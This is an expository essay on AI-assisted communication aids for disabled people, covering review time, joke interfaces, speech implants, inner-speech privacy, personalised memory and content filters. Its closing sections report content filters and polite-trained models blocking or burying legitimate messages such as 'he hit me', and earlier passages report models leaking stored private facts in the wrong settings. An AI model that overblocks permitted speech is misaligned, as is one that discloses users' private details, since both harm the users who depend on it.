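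A separate "speak" press is harder to justify by time alone. Suppose the press takes as long as typing one character. Without the press, the device might speak a wrong sentence, and the user would have to type "I meant help" and play it, which takes 13 selections. The extra press saves time only if it prevents more than one such repair in every 13 messages. This holds at any typing speed, since a slow typist spends longer on both the press and the repair. But a wrong message to a nurse can do much more harm than the time lost correcting it. Among friends, a short delay may do more harm than an odd word, so it makes sense to let the user turn the extra press on and off.

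### When predictions make typing slower

In *Design and Analysis of Intelligent Text Entry Systems with Function Structure Models*, Kristensson and Müllners (2021) analysed the same trade-off for word prediction on phones. Their simulated typist took 0.26 seconds to press a key and 0.45 seconds to react to a set of predictions, and copied messages from a collection of emails written on mobile devices. Three rules set the shortest word worth looking up, how many letters to type before looking, and how long to keep looking if the right word did not appear.

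Depending on these rules, typing ranged from 8.8 words per minute slower than unassisted typing to 2.9 faster. Looking at the predictions before typing any letters generally slowed the typist down. Typing sped up only when the typist entered at least two letters first. The best strategy was to ignore predictions for words shorter than six letters and type three letters of longer words before looking.

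That strategy saved only 9.4% of keystrokes. Other strategies saved more than 40% but were slower than typing without predictions, because the typist spent so much time checking the list. Kristensson and Müllners also cite an experiment by Quinn and Zhai in which typing was slowest on the keyboard that showed suggestions most often, even though that keyboard saved more keystrokes.

At 0.26 seconds per key, the simulated typist would type about 46 words per minute without help, far faster than most people in AAC research. Kristensson and Müllners varied the key time only between 0.15 and 0.65 seconds. They found that when reacting to predictions took longer relative to pressing a key, the best strategy was to look at predictions less often and only for longer words. By the same logic, someone who needs several seconds for each key should look earlier and more often. This inference agrees with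 the time model but extends their result well beyond the speeds they simulated.

But slow typists do not always benefit from predictions. Kristensson and Müllners cite 1990s studies of assistive technology for people with motor disabilities, in which the mental effort of attending to predictions often outweighed the keystrokes saved. Some users also read slowly or find it hard to move their eyes between the keyboard and the list of predictions, so a designer cannot tell from typing speed alone whether someone will benefit.

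In *Let's Look Before We Leap*, Zisk and Niemeijer (2025) describe review as trading motor effort for cognitive effort. Both work for AssistiveWare, a Dutch maker of AAC apps. Zisk leads its AAC research and uses AAC. They expect AI-written messages to help mainly people who are fully literate and have significant motor disabilities. They argue that for others, prompting the model, waiting for its answer and checking it often takes longer than typing the message.

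Their handout argues this without reporting any timings of its own, but the argument fits both the time model and the phone simulations. It also accounts for physical and mental effort, which neither calculation includes. A person whose arm tires after a few sentences may want fewer movements even if each message takes longer. Someone who loses concentration in the afternoon may prefer typing familiar words to comparing four similar sentences.

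### Accepting a sentence that is close enough

The time model assumes that users reject every candidate that does not fit, but they can also accept a poor one and move on. This makes the failure rate look lower and the system look faster, even though the device has said something other than what the user meant.

Waller and colleagues note that someone using stored text may play a sentence because it is "good enough" and rewriting it would take too long. An AAC user in another study similarly said "accept is good enough". Zisk and Niemeijer note that people without disabilities also use AI text without checking it, even in academic papers. Accepting a rough match can be sensible, but the decision is different when the only alternative takes several minutes.

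Better predictions may not solve this problem. In *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing*, Li and Feit (2026) built a simulated phone typist that learned by trial and error when to look at suggestions. When the suggestions became more accurate, the typist used more of them, but this could lead to overreliance and more failures. An accuracy of around 60–70% gave the best balance. That figure applies to single words on a phone and should not be a target for whole sentences on a communication aid. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a more accurate model needs less checking.

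Li and Feit also cite eye-tracking research showing that people often look at suggestions without choosing one, and sometimes keep typing even when the right word is on the screen. Selecting a suggestion can take up to three times as long as an ordinary keystroke. People therefore miss good suggestions as well as accept bad ones. Researchers cannot detect either mistake from a log of accepted suggestions unless they also know what the person meant to say.

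### Four interfaces for telling a joke in time

Jokes leave unusually little time for review, because even a perfect sentence is of little use after the subject has changed. In *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2025) built four interfaces that offered different amounts of control over an AI-written joke. Weinberg, who has used AAC for more than 11 years, types fast, but the moment for a joke has often passed before he finishes.

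All four interfaces used a microphone to transcribe the conversation and an LLM to suggest jokes.

| Interface | How the user steers the joke | What appears | Review before speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context Bubble Selection | Chooses lines from the transcript, then keywords from those lines | Several jokes | The chosen joke goes into a text box, where the user can edit it before playing it |
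| Keywords | Chooses from six keywords taken from the last five sentences | One joke, with a button for another | As above |
| Wizard | Chooses keywords, then ideas associated with them | Three jokes | The user reads the list, but clicking a joke speaks it at once |
| Full-auto | No steering needed | One joke, with a button for another | The user can make small edits before playing it |

The researchers first interviewed seven AAC users about humour. Four said expressing themselves well mattered more than good timing, and three put timing first, though six of the seven said they had only a short time to deliver a joke. Five of the seven then tried the interfaces. They used touch, a keyboard, a joystick mouse or eye gaze, and one woman relied on a researcher to enter her selections because her device could not connect to the internet. Each person had up to four invented conversations with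 a researcher, such as choosing a party costume or ordering a pizza, and rated the interface after each one.

Context Bubble Selection did best at matching what people wanted to say, with positive ratings from three of the five. Four rated its timing positively because people could go straight to the remark they wanted to joke about, even though it needed more clicks than some of the others. But nobody rated it positively for helpfulness. The man with the joystick mouse and the man who used eye gaze found it hard to scroll through the transcript, and neither used the feature for selecting lines from it.

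Keywords was quicker to operate, but three people rated it negatively on how well it matched their intentions. The keywords they wanted did not always appear, and one participant complained that jokes used the right keywords but did not fit the conversation. Another found the interface easy but said she sometimes felt she "wasn't in control". She suggested letting people type the keywords themselves.

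Wizard gave people more influence over the joke but required extra steps. One woman chose the keyword "shirt" and the association "size", rejected the first set of jokes and found one about a shirt big enough for a T-rex. She told six jokes this way. The woman who relied on a researcher opened the joke feature only once, and the man using eye gaze never opened it. Three participants found Wizard very helpful and two did not find it helpful, probably because of differences in how much effort each click took them.

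Four people tried Full-auto, and three rated it as effective or very effective. Weinberg and colleagues conclude that AAC users will give up some agency when timing is critical. The recordings suggest a more complicated picture:

- One participant asked for a new joke at least 24 times and used only three of the suggestions, editing each one. Otherwise they typed their own jokes, sometimes taking ideas from the screen. They gave up speed and kept control.
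- The man with the joystick mouse also looked through several jokes and made small changes before using one.
- The man using eye gaze typed every comment himself, probably because his on-screen keyboard covered the suggestions.
- The woman who relied on a researcher used two jokes, each time taking the first one without editing it.

Only the last of these people clearly gave up control of the wording to save time. When the researcher asked what she thought of pineapple on pizza, she let the AI answer for her. It called the combination "strangely delicious", which may or may not have been her own opinion. She later said the AI had matched her intentions "and also influenced it".

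The study is good evidence that some AAC users want a quick, simple option for jokes, but weak evidence that most would give up control to get one. It tested only five people in short, scripted situations, and its timing scores are participants' ratings rather than measured delays. Participants' access methods also differed enough to affect the result, because someone who cannot scroll easily gets very little control from an interface that offers it through scrolling.

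The researchers recommend fewer actions, fewer options on the screen at once and pages that do not scroll. They also recommend showing a transcript, since one participant said that reading the conversation helped her think of jokes. A transcript can therefore help users come up with their own ideas, even when they ignore every AI suggestion.

### Speech implants and the missing keystroke

A brain implant that decodes speech works without a keyboard, so a computer has to detect from brain activity that the person is trying to speak, and then work out the words. With other aids, pressing a key at least shows that the user meant to enter something.

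*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest test of such a system in everyday life. UC Davis Health (2026) identifies the user as Casey Harrell, a man with ALS who has very little intelligible speech. Surgeons implanted four small grids with a total of 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that coordinates speech. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, compared with about 6.3 when he typed with a head-controlled mouse.

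Every 80 milliseconds, the decoder estimates which of 39 English speech sounds Harrell is trying to make, or whether he is silent. These estimates are uncertain, so a language model with a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words combines them with predictions of which words tend to follow one another. Words appear on the screen as he speaks. When he finishes, the system searches the possible sentences again, and an LLM scores them to help choose the likeliest. Later in the study, the researchers also gave the LLM his recent sentences as context.

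The large vocabulary lets Harrell say almost anything, but it gives the decoder more chances to choose the wrong word. The team's earlier paper about him, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, reports 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary on the first day. On the second day, the vocabulary grew to 125,000 words and accuracy was 90.2%, rising to 97.5% with more training.

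Language models also make the remaining errors look like ordinary English. One sentence in the 2026 study read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". Harrell rated it "mostly correct", so at least one word was wrong, but a conversation partner could not tell which. Random letters would have alerted both people to the problem.

After each sentence, Harrell can correct the text, rate its accuracy and choose whether a synthetic version of his old voice speaks it. He selects an option by holding his gaze on its button for half a second to a second, or with a cursor that he moves through the implant. At first, he could correct a sentence only by choosing from the five most likely versions. The researchers later let him replace, insert or delete individual words and ask for new suggestions.

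| Harrell's rating of the sentence | Share of 183,060 sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct immediately | 53.3% |
| Correct after he edited it | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | about 8% |

Card and colleagues report that 92% of sentences were at least mostly correct, a total that includes sentences Harrell had to fix. Only about two-thirds ended up fully correct. The researchers relied on Harrell's ratings because they had no independent record of what he meant to say. He rated strictly, counting "cat" instead of "cats" as an error, and he often ran several sentences together, which made a perfect result less likely.

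In the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, he said he usually tried to fix sentences with a single mistake but skipped ones that were "completely hot garbage". Once he opened the correction screen, he could nearly always improve a sentence, but he estimated that he got it completely right only 30–40% of the time. He called a sentence "mostly correct" if at least about two-thirds of it was right.

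He could also turn the rating step off when it got in the way, and did so three or four times a week, sometimes because his chair was too far from the eye tracker and sometimes because he needed to speak quickly in an emergency. He estimated that this affected less than 1% of his sentences.

Harrell's corrections helped the research as well as the conversation. The system retrained its decoder on sentences he confirmed as correct, and he began checking every sentence that had one mistake after the researchers told him how important this was. He might correct fewer sentences if he were thinking only about the person he was talking to.

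Compared with most people who type, Harrell spends much less time reviewing a sentence relative to composing it. His sentences averaged nearly 11 words, which take about 11 or 12 seconds to say at 56 words per minute. With the newer decoder, the final text was typically ready 1.2 seconds after he stopped for sentences shorter than 20 words, and about 5 seconds after for longer ones. A quick rating adds about a second, but correcting words takes longer.

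Harrell had particular trouble with short replies. He said the decoder worked much better when it had more context than a sentence of three words or fewer provides. He also suspected that most of the completely incorrect sentences came from his "obsession about trying to get the exact right word". Both observations make sense for a system that relies on word patterns, because a short or unusual phrase provides less evidence of the intended words. But people often need to give short replies quickly, and they may choose an unusual word because an ordinary one wouldn't express what they mean.

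Harrell was free to use whichever method he preferred, and he gradually stopped trying to make sound and began to mouth words silently, which he found less tiring. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, this raised his speed from about 31 to 50 words per minute, but accuracy fell from over 99% to 96.5%.

Decoded words appeared on the screen before Harrell rated them, and the researchers displayed recent sentences there to help partners follow the conversation. Anyone who could see the screen could therefore read a mistake before he could correct it, even if the synthetic voice stayed off until he confirmed the sentence.

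Some implants still let users choose individual letters. Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes one that assigns letters to finger movements, which the user attempts while looking at a keyboard. One participant reached 22 words per minute, with errors in 1.6% of words. A language model still processes the letters and can introduce a word the person did not intend, but the letters are a more direct record of the person's choices than decoded speech sounds are.

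### Keeping inner speech private

Many people talk to themselves silently while they think, read or count. An implant that decodes attempts to speak could pick up some of this inner speech and display something the user meant to keep private. Reviewing the text afterwards would come too late if someone else could see the screen.

Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues investigated this risk in four people with implants, including Harrell, in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (*Cell*, 2025). They found that imagined words produced weaker but similar patterns to attempted words in some speech areas. In three participants, a decoder trained only on attempted speech could recognise imagined sentences from a small vocabulary better than chance.

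The researchers also looked for inner speech that participants had not been told to produce. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, without instructions to count in words. The decoder's numbers tended to rise during each trial, which suggests it was picking up silent counting. When people thought freely about topics such as a favourite film quotation, however, most of the output was gibberish. The experiments show that an implant can reveal fragments of private speech, but not that it can transcribe a person's thoughts.

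Some users may want a device that decodes inner speech, since imagining a sentence takes less effort than trying to say it. Kunz and colleagues tested one in real time with three people who deliberately imagined sentences shown on a screen. With 50 possible words, the decoder got between 14% and 33% of words wrong. With 125,000 possible words, it got 26% to 54% wrong in tests with two people. At those error rates, users would need to correct many sentences.

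The researchers tested a different safeguard for each type of implant. For a device that should respond only to attempted speech, they trained the decoder on attempted and imagined sentences, labelling the attempted ones with their sounds and the imagined ones as silence. This works because overall brain activity differs between trying to say a word and imagining it, even when the patterns for the word itself are similar. The difference was present even in a man who could move only his eyes.

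In tests on recorded brain activity, the new training largely stopped the decoder from responding to imagined sentences without making it worse at decoding attempted speech. This safeguard adds no extra step to a conversation, although users must first provide examples of inner speech for training. Kunz and colleagues have not yet shown that it works while someone is using the device.

A device designed to decode inner speech cannot treat it as silence, so the researchers gave one woman with ALS a keyword that she had to imagine before the system would decode anything else. In real-time tests, the system was right about whether she had imagined the keyword 98.75% of the time. That figure and its margin of error match one mistake in 80 trials, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 7%.

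The keyword protects privacy much as a separate "speak" press does for a typed message, but it comes before the text appears instead of afterwards. It adds a word each time the user unlocks the system. If the system misses the keyword, the user has to repeat it. If the system detects the keyword by mistake, private words may appear on the screen. The overall accuracy figure combines these two errors, even though the second could do much more harm.

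Even a small error rate would matter to Harrell, who averaged about 412 sentences on each day he used his implant. If he had to unlock the system before every sentence and it made one mistake in 80, he would face about five mistakes a day. He could reduce the number by leaving the system unlocked for a whole conversation, but then the keyword would no longer protect his thoughts between sentences.

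## Learning from a user's past conversations while keeping them private

A communication aid can also expose things the user has already said by repeating them in front of the wrong person. This risk comes with personalisation, which adapts the model to one user using facts about them or records of what they have said. A general model lacks details such as the name of the user's sister or the language they speak at home. Zisk and Niemeijer note that AAC users often have unusual vocabularies and writing patterns, so giving a model their transcripts makes its suggestions more authentic but reduces their privacy.

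### Three ways to personalise a model

The simplest way is to write down a few facts about the user, which the software adds to the prompt, the text the model receives before it generates anything. KWickChat did this with invented characters. General assistants such as ChatGPT also compile profiles themselves, and *PersistBench* (2026) reports that they usually add a fixed set of stored facts to every conversation. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 profile entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had entries containing health information.

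With a profile, the model receives every fact each time and has to select the ones that suit the occasion. The CIMemories test gives models a stored profile and a task, such as applying for a bank loan, and checks whether they share facts that are inappropriate for that task. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites violation rates of up to 69% for leading models. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that even when a model never mentions a fact, an observer can sometimes infer from its text that a particular memory was in the prompt.

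A retrieval system stores a larger collection of records and sends the model only those that seem relevant. *SocializeChat* transcribes what the partner says, extracts keywords and finds 40 related words for each one. It then counts how many of these words appear in each stored memory and adds the three memories with the most matches to the prompt. If the partner mentions a walk in the park, the software might find a memory of fishing there with friends. It also saves each conversation for use in later ones.

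SocializeChat's users set one of three levels of closeness for each conversation partner. Eleven of the 16 participants said it was important for suggestions to reflect closeness. The prompt tells the model to be polite and leave out all details from the memories at the lowest level, and to discuss them at the highest. But the model receives the memories at every level, so privacy depends on it following the instruction. In the published example, the four suggestions range from distant to very familiar, and anyone who can see the screen can read all of them.

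The third way is fine-tuning, which further trains the model itself on text the user has written. The model can learn grammar, humour and slang that would be hard to describe in a profile, but it can also memorise private facts. Fine-tuning may also make a model more likely to bring up private facts stored outside it in the wrong context. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to be helpful may mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

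| Method | Data it needs | Where private details can leak | How to remove one detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile | A few lines of facts | The prompt, and any suggestion, because every fact is always present | Delete the line |
| Retrieval | Stored memories or conversations, often including the partner's words | The stored collection, the records sent with each prompt, and suggestions based on them | Delete the record and any copies or summaries |
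| Further training | Usually hundreds or thousands of messages | The upload for training, and any later suggestion | Retrain the model without it |

### Seven months of one man's messages

*I, Robot?* gives a detailed account of further training in everyday life. Its lead author and only participant is Tobias Weinberg, who also led the study of joke interfaces. He grew up in Argentina and uses English and Spanish. He types on his phone in large letters and usually shows people the screen instead of playing a synthetic voice.

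From November 2024 to May 2025, Weinberg used a custom app for his face-to-face conversations. It looked like the notes app he had used before. It logged 19,764 messages, averaging 8.5 words each, and recorded only his side of the conversations. He could add a description of the topic and setting, but he found it impossible to mark where each conversation began and ended. For example, in one evening at a bar he might discuss guitar chords, a friend's father's health and philosophy with different people. He eventually grouped the messages by day.

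Before training, he removed messages he did not want to disclose, and an automatic filter removed another 269 that it classed as offensive. He had to upload the text to OpenAI to use the training service. He didn't trust a model to judge when swearing or a dark joke was appropriate, so he kept those for himself.

The researchers split each message after every word and trained GPT-4.1-mini to supply the rest, which cost about $120. A ten-word message produced nine training examples, and its last word was part of the correct answer in all nine, so a detail could appear many times in training even if Weinberg had mentioned it only once. The model reached 81.2% accuracy on its training text but only 40.3% on text held back for testing, which suggests it memorised a lot of his wording. The researchers wanted a close fit to his habits, but memorisation also makes private details more likely to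 resurface.

Weinberg then used the app as his main communication aid from June to August 2025. Each time he finished a word, the model could suggest a continuation in faint text. He could accept all of it, accept only the first part or keep typing. The model received only the unfinished message, with no information about earlier turns or who he was talking to.

### What changed in his conversations

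The logging changed what he said before there was any model. Within two weeks he was swearing less, avoiding gossip with the doorman and holding back dark jokes. When he wanted to complain to a friend about a neighbour, he went back to his old notes app. This complicates the trade-off between authenticity and privacy, because a longer log is less useful if the person stops talking naturally.

During the three months with the model, Weinberg accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, taking 7.5 words on average. His diary ratings averaged 3.94 out of 5 for control and 3.61 for helpfulness. His speed averaged 41.7 words per minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but it varied too much for the difference to be strong evidence that suggestions made him faster.

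The suggestions were most useful when he explained his research. At one meeting, he accepted nine of them in full, adding 74 words. They were far less useful when he helped a friend debug code, where he rejected 738 and accepted two. He also felt the model steering him towards familiar topics. Once he accepted a phrase about a study that was accurate, though he hadn't planned to say it.

The model represented some parts of his identity very well. It switched between English and Argentine Spanish within a sentence, as he does, and he needed to type only 8 of the 25 words in one explanation of his work. It had much less chance to learn his ruder humour, because he had censored it while talking and filtered it out before training.

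The model also suggested private details in inappropriate settings. When he began telling his family history, it added accurate details that he had mentioned only once or twice in the training data. It suggested references to his religion when he introduced himself in an academic setting and when he asked a labmate about the weekend.

Weinberg could not prevent this by reviewing suggestions before accepting them, because people often read his screen as he typed. They saw suggestions before he had decided whether to use them, and sometimes mistook those suggestions for his own words. Hiding the screen would have slowed the conversation, because people would have had to wait for him to finish.

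Weinberg is only one person, and he helped build the system. He types on a full keyboard, so he could ignore nearly every suggestion without losing much time. Someone who needs several minutes to type a sentence would have a stronger reason to accept a suggestion that reveals more than they wanted.

### The partner's side of the conversation

Weinberg's log contained none of his partners' words, but it could still contain information about them, such as the health of a friend's father. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice-based memory assistant, points out that a record of a conversation belongs partly to people other than the user. The assistant's designers therefore require a visible sign of recording, records that people can review and reliable deletion, rather than making these optional.

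Leaving out the partner's words can make suggestions much worse. Without the preceding conversation, SpeakFaster's success rate in simulations fell from about two-thirds to one-third. The earlier time model gives a rough estimate of the time lost, although it is based on keywords rather than initials. For someone who types 10 words per minute, using the AI would take about 58 seconds on average with the partner's words and 82 without them, compared with 72 for ordinary typing. If the partner refuses to let the device listen, this user would be faster with the AI off. The one-switch user would still save a little time with the AI, taking about 531 seconds instead of 554, but would take about 346 if the partner's words were included.

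Conversation partners may well refuse to be recorded. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025) cites a survey in which fewer than half of respondents were comfortable with an always-listening device recording them. *LLAMAPIE* (2025), which describes an assistant that gives hints through an earpiece, notes that 38 US states allow recording if one participant consents, while the others require everyone's consent.

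A user can quickly ask a conversation partner's permission with a stored phrase. Getting permission is harder in a café or on a hospital ward, where the microphone also picks up people outside the conversation. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) proposes training models to refuse questions about bystanders, but the device has already captured their speech by then. Deleting the transcript when the conversation ends would keep the speed advantage without building up a record of the partner, but the next time they met, the model could not use anything the partner had said before.

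AAC users have their own objections to recording. *Aging Up AAC* (2024) found that autistic adults were very sceptical of speech recognition in their devices and did not want every conversation added to a model that everyone could use.

### Using AI without trusting it

*I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 20 disabled people, including one AAC user. The groups discussed generative AI in general, including chatbots and image describers. Seventeen participants had used such tools, and nobody trusted them unconditionally. One woman thought companies were probably selling her data. Another participant distrusted AI but relied on it because they were having trouble finding work and struggled to communicate in the way employers expected.

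Many participants were willing to tell a chatbot about their disability because they got better answers. They protected other information by using a false name, withholding their address or income, or asking a trusted person to read a document instead of the chatbot. One trained his own model locally. Most of these tactics would not work on a communication aid that logs everything, because users need to give their real name when introducing themselves to a colleague and their address when taking a taxi home.

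Johnson and colleagues conclude that people often keep using AI because they lack a good alternative. A maker therefore can't treat continued use as evidence that customers are happy with how it handles their data, especially when they need the device to speak.

Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults about assistants that remember past conversations. Participants were relieved not to have to explain their needs repeatedly, but details about their disability appeared where they did not belong. They saw the same disclosure both as telling a non-judgmental assistant and as giving data to a company that stores it. A safeguard that protects data from the company may not stop a communication aid from revealing private details in front of a friend.

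### Keeping the data on the device

Processing on the device mainly protects users from companies. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes how developers adapted a speech recogniser entirely on the user's own machine, so recordings never leave it. They published the steps so that others could do the same. Commercial cloud services may keep audio or use it to improve their models, and *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) warns that the services' policies can change. It suggests using local models where privacy matters most, though they may be less accurate.

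Local processing matters a great deal to some people. In a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, cited by Taheri and colleagues, 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI to a human for reading sensitive documents if the AI neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI if the images went to a technology company.

Keeping conversations on the device usually means using a smaller model that writes less well. Weinberg tried models small enough to run on a device, but their suggestions often felt generic or failed to capture his mix of languages. One, Gemma 3, became much less coherent after training. He chose a cloud model instead, which couldn't offer suggestions without a connection. He judged the models himself on a few prompts, such as "hello, I'm", and newer small models may do better. Even with a local model, the suggestions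 would still have revealed his religion to anyone reading the screen.

### Separate memories for different audiences

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule for deciding which memories a model may see. The software labels each memory with the people who were present when it was recorded. It adds the memory to a prompt only if

*V* ⊆ *A*

where *V* is the set of people present now and *A* is the memory's original audience. In words, everyone present now must also have been there before. If the software can't tell who is present, it uses only public facts.

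Suppose a user has told their sister about a biopsy, and has told her and Ben together about a holiday. The user's football team is public knowledge.

| Who is with the user | What the model may see |
|---|---|
| Sister | Biopsy, holiday, football team |
| Ben | Holiday, football team |
| Sister and Ben | Holiday, football team |
| Someone the device can't identify | Football team |

This rule is stricter than SocializeChat's closeness levels because the model never receives information about the biopsy when Ben is there, so it can't mention or hint at it. In 79 artificial scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the prompt. That result follows from the rule, and Liu has not tested how well the rule works for users.

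The rule also blocks some harmless suggestions. If the user tells their sister and Ben about a new job in separate conversations, the software stores two memories with different audiences. When all three meet, it can't use either memory, even though everyone already knows about the job. Liu accepts this because merging the memories would require the software to guess who knows what.

Liu's design reads the list of participants from a messaging channel, but a communication aid used face to face has no such list. The user could select each person who arrives, which would be slow with a single switch. A camera or voice recognition could identify people automatically, but would collect more data about everyone nearby. The list would also need to include anyone who can read the screen, even if the user isn't talking to them.

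The rule can't separate facts inside a fine-tuned model because they have no audience labels there. *I, Robot?* suggests using several smaller models for different sides of a person's identity. The device would still have to choose the right model for the people present.

### Pausing, deleting and tracing memories

A pause button would have let Weinberg complain about his neighbour without changing apps. Pausing and resuming takes two selections, which take a fast typist about a second but an average one-switch user over 18 seconds. The user also has to remember to pause before saying something private. Four of the eight people who discussed controls for individual messages with Taheri and colleagues did not want them. Participants preferred to control where information could be used, how long the system kept it and who had access to it. A device could, for example, always stop logging when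 the user talks to a particular person, but the model would then never learn how the user talks to that person, who may be someone very close to them.

Users who change their minds later can delete a stored message, but they have to find it first. Reviewing Weinberg's 19,764 messages at two seconds each would take about 11 hours. Automatic deletion after a fixed period avoids this work, but it removes old stories that the user might want to tell again. If a model has been fine-tuned on a message, deleting the message isn't enough, because the model may still reproduce it until someone retrains the model.

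Showing users which memory led to a suggestion can make that memory easier to delete. Participants in Taheri and colleagues' study wanted to know where remembered information came from, and Liu's design links every memory in a prompt to its source. A retrieval system such as SocializeChat would need to list only three memories. Users couldn't be sure from the list which of them influenced the sentence, and reading it takes time. The list could also reveal private memories to someone looking at the screen, so it should appear only when the user asks for it.

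### A voice that a company can change

Users can personalise the sound of their speech as well as the words, and this also makes them depend on whoever holds the model. For *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, Weinberg and colleagues surveyed 53 AAC users and interviewed six. Three-quarters of those surveyed said it was important that their voice reflect their cultural identity, and 57% said personalisation was difficult.

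The interviewees tried voices that ElevenLabs, an AI service, generated from written descriptions. They first wrote their own description, then answered ten questions about their culture and language, which software used to write a second one. The voices from the second description matched their culture better on average, but the rating for "feels like a version of my own voice" rose only from 3.33 to 3.50 out of 5. With six people and no controlled comparison, these scores are only suggestive.

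Their comments show why similarity is hard to judge. One man chose a voice because it reminded him of his late stepfather. Another, an Argentine, sent a clip of an Argentine voice to friends who had known him for years through a Mexican one, and they told him it wasn't him.

A written description of a voice reveals less than the recordings needed to clone one, but it gives the user no more control over the service. Weinberg had spent a long time refining an Argentine voice for presentations when ElevenLabs updated its model and the voice began to vary unpredictably, sometimes changing accent mid-sentence. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) raises but does not answer the questions of who owns a cloned voice and who controls a model trained on someone's speech.

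Weinberg and his co-authors want companies to keep earlier versions of a voice and get the user's consent before changing it. Companies would have to keep old models running, and users who stayed with an old version could miss improvements such as better pronunciation of names. But users could try a new voice in private before deciding whether to let other people hear it.

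## Content filters and the pull toward ordinary wording

A company that supplies a synthetic voice can also object to what its users say with it. Joyce Esser, a British woman with motor neurone disease, used ElevenLabs to recreate her old voice from recordings. After she typed "Come on, Hunnie, get your arse in gear!!", the company warned her about inappropriate language, then banned her. The reason for the ban remained unclear, but the company later apologised and restored her account, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025).

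Esser chose and typed every word herself. When an LLM helps write the message, it can limit what the user says in two other ways. A content filter may refuse a message or replace it with a milder one. The model may also rank an unusual message so low that it never appears among the suggestions, even though nobody meant to forbid it.

### Other people's choice of words

AAC users faced restricted vocabulary long before LLMs. In "Taboo or not Taboo", a 2026 conference talk listed in the Communication Matters booklet, AAC user Jamie Preece and speech and language therapist Becky Fry argue for unrestricted vocabulary, including slang, swear words and words about sex, crime or abuse. They object to other people withholding these words, which they say can leave someone unable to report abuse, express emotions or explore their identity. Preece, who calls words "thinking tools", says that taking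 control of his vocabulary changed his thinking as well as his communication.

*Uncensored AAC* (Strickler, 2022) describes how these restrictions come about. People who program a device may leave out words they dislike, substitute politer ones, or underestimate what the user can understand. Some don't know current slang, or forget to update a child's vocabulary as the child grows up. In interviews from 2011 that Strickler summarises, AAC users aged 10 to 19 said they depended on parents, therapists or teachers to add words. Asked about slang, one replied, "THAT'S WHAT TEENAGERS USE AND I AM ONE." Another study she cites listed the words that mattered most to an adolescent AAC user, which included several swear words as well as "stop" and "leave me alone".

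The restrictions can also affect safety. In a 2003 study of 40 adult AAC users, also cited by Strickler, 45% had experienced crime or abuse, and 28% had reported it to the police. In another study, 73% to 88% of participants said they had no way to communicate about healthy sexuality and related topics. Someone without words for body parts or sexual acts will struggle to describe an assault, though these figures don't prove that missing words kept people from going to the police. Victims may also fear losing a carer or not being believed. *Empowering AAC Users Through Access to Taboo, Slang, and Sexual Health Vocabulary* (Brazas and Speaker-Christensen, 2025) adds that people need sexual vocabulary to set boundaries and discuss consent.

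By 2022, some apps included pages of swear words or symbols for sex and body parts, while others still needed someone to add them. People who could spell mostly avoided this problem, but a filter on an AI writing tool can restrict their wording too.

### How a sentence disappears from the list

A communication aid built on a general-purpose LLM can filter a message at several points. The model's developer may have trained it to decline certain requests or answer them mildly. The maker of the aid may add a prompt instruction such as "keep suggestions polite". A separate program, called a classifier, may score the user's input or the model's output for violence, sex or harassment and block anything above a set threshold. The app may also check the text against a list of banned words. The maker of the aid controls only some of these filters and may not know when the model's developer changes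 the others.

A low ranking can hide a sentence even without a filter. Suppose a user types "hhm" for "he hit me". The letters also fit "he helped me", "he hugged me", "he heard me", "he hates me" and "he hired me". If the model ranks all five higher, a screen that shows five candidates will leave out "he hit me". The user will also get a list without that sentence if the model ranks it second but a filter removes it.

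Filtering and low ranking have different remedies, though. If a nurse has just asked about a bruise, the context should move "he hit me" up the ranking, but it will not switch off a filter that blocks violence. Typing more letters also helps with a low ranking, as does reducing the model's weight, though only in a system that predicts letters.

Content filters and the pull toward ordinary wording can overlap. Training a model to be polite lowers the probability of rude sentences, so turning off a separate filter may not bring them back.

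Sentences that a model rates as unusual may be routine for the person using it. Griffiths and colleagues point out that LLMs learn mainly from text written by non-disabled people. Someone who types "inmh" for "I need my hoist" may see "I need more help" and "I need my husband" first. Moulam (2026), an AAC user, warns in *Techno-ethics, AI and AAC* that replacing a model designed for AAC users with a mainstream one could force them to spell out words the new model fails to predict.

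### Reporting an assault, or swearing at a friend

A user who wants to say "My carer hit me last night" might type the keywords "carer hit" and expect the model to write the sentence. If there is no filter and the model offers a suitable sentence on the first try, this takes 10 selections, nine for the characters and one to choose and speak the sentence. Typing the sentence in full takes 27, including the press that speaks it.

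| Type of filter | Reporting the assault | Swearing at a friend | Extra selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block on all text | The device won't speak the sentence, even if the user types every letter | The device won't speak the swear word | No amount of typing helps, unless the user finds wording that passes |
| Warning | The device asks the user to confirm, then speaks | The same, though the joke may come too late | 1 |
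| Filter on suggestions only | The model won't write the sentence, but the user can type it | The model won't offer the swear word, but the user can type it | For the assault report, 17 if the user types it all from the start, or 26 if they try the keywords first |

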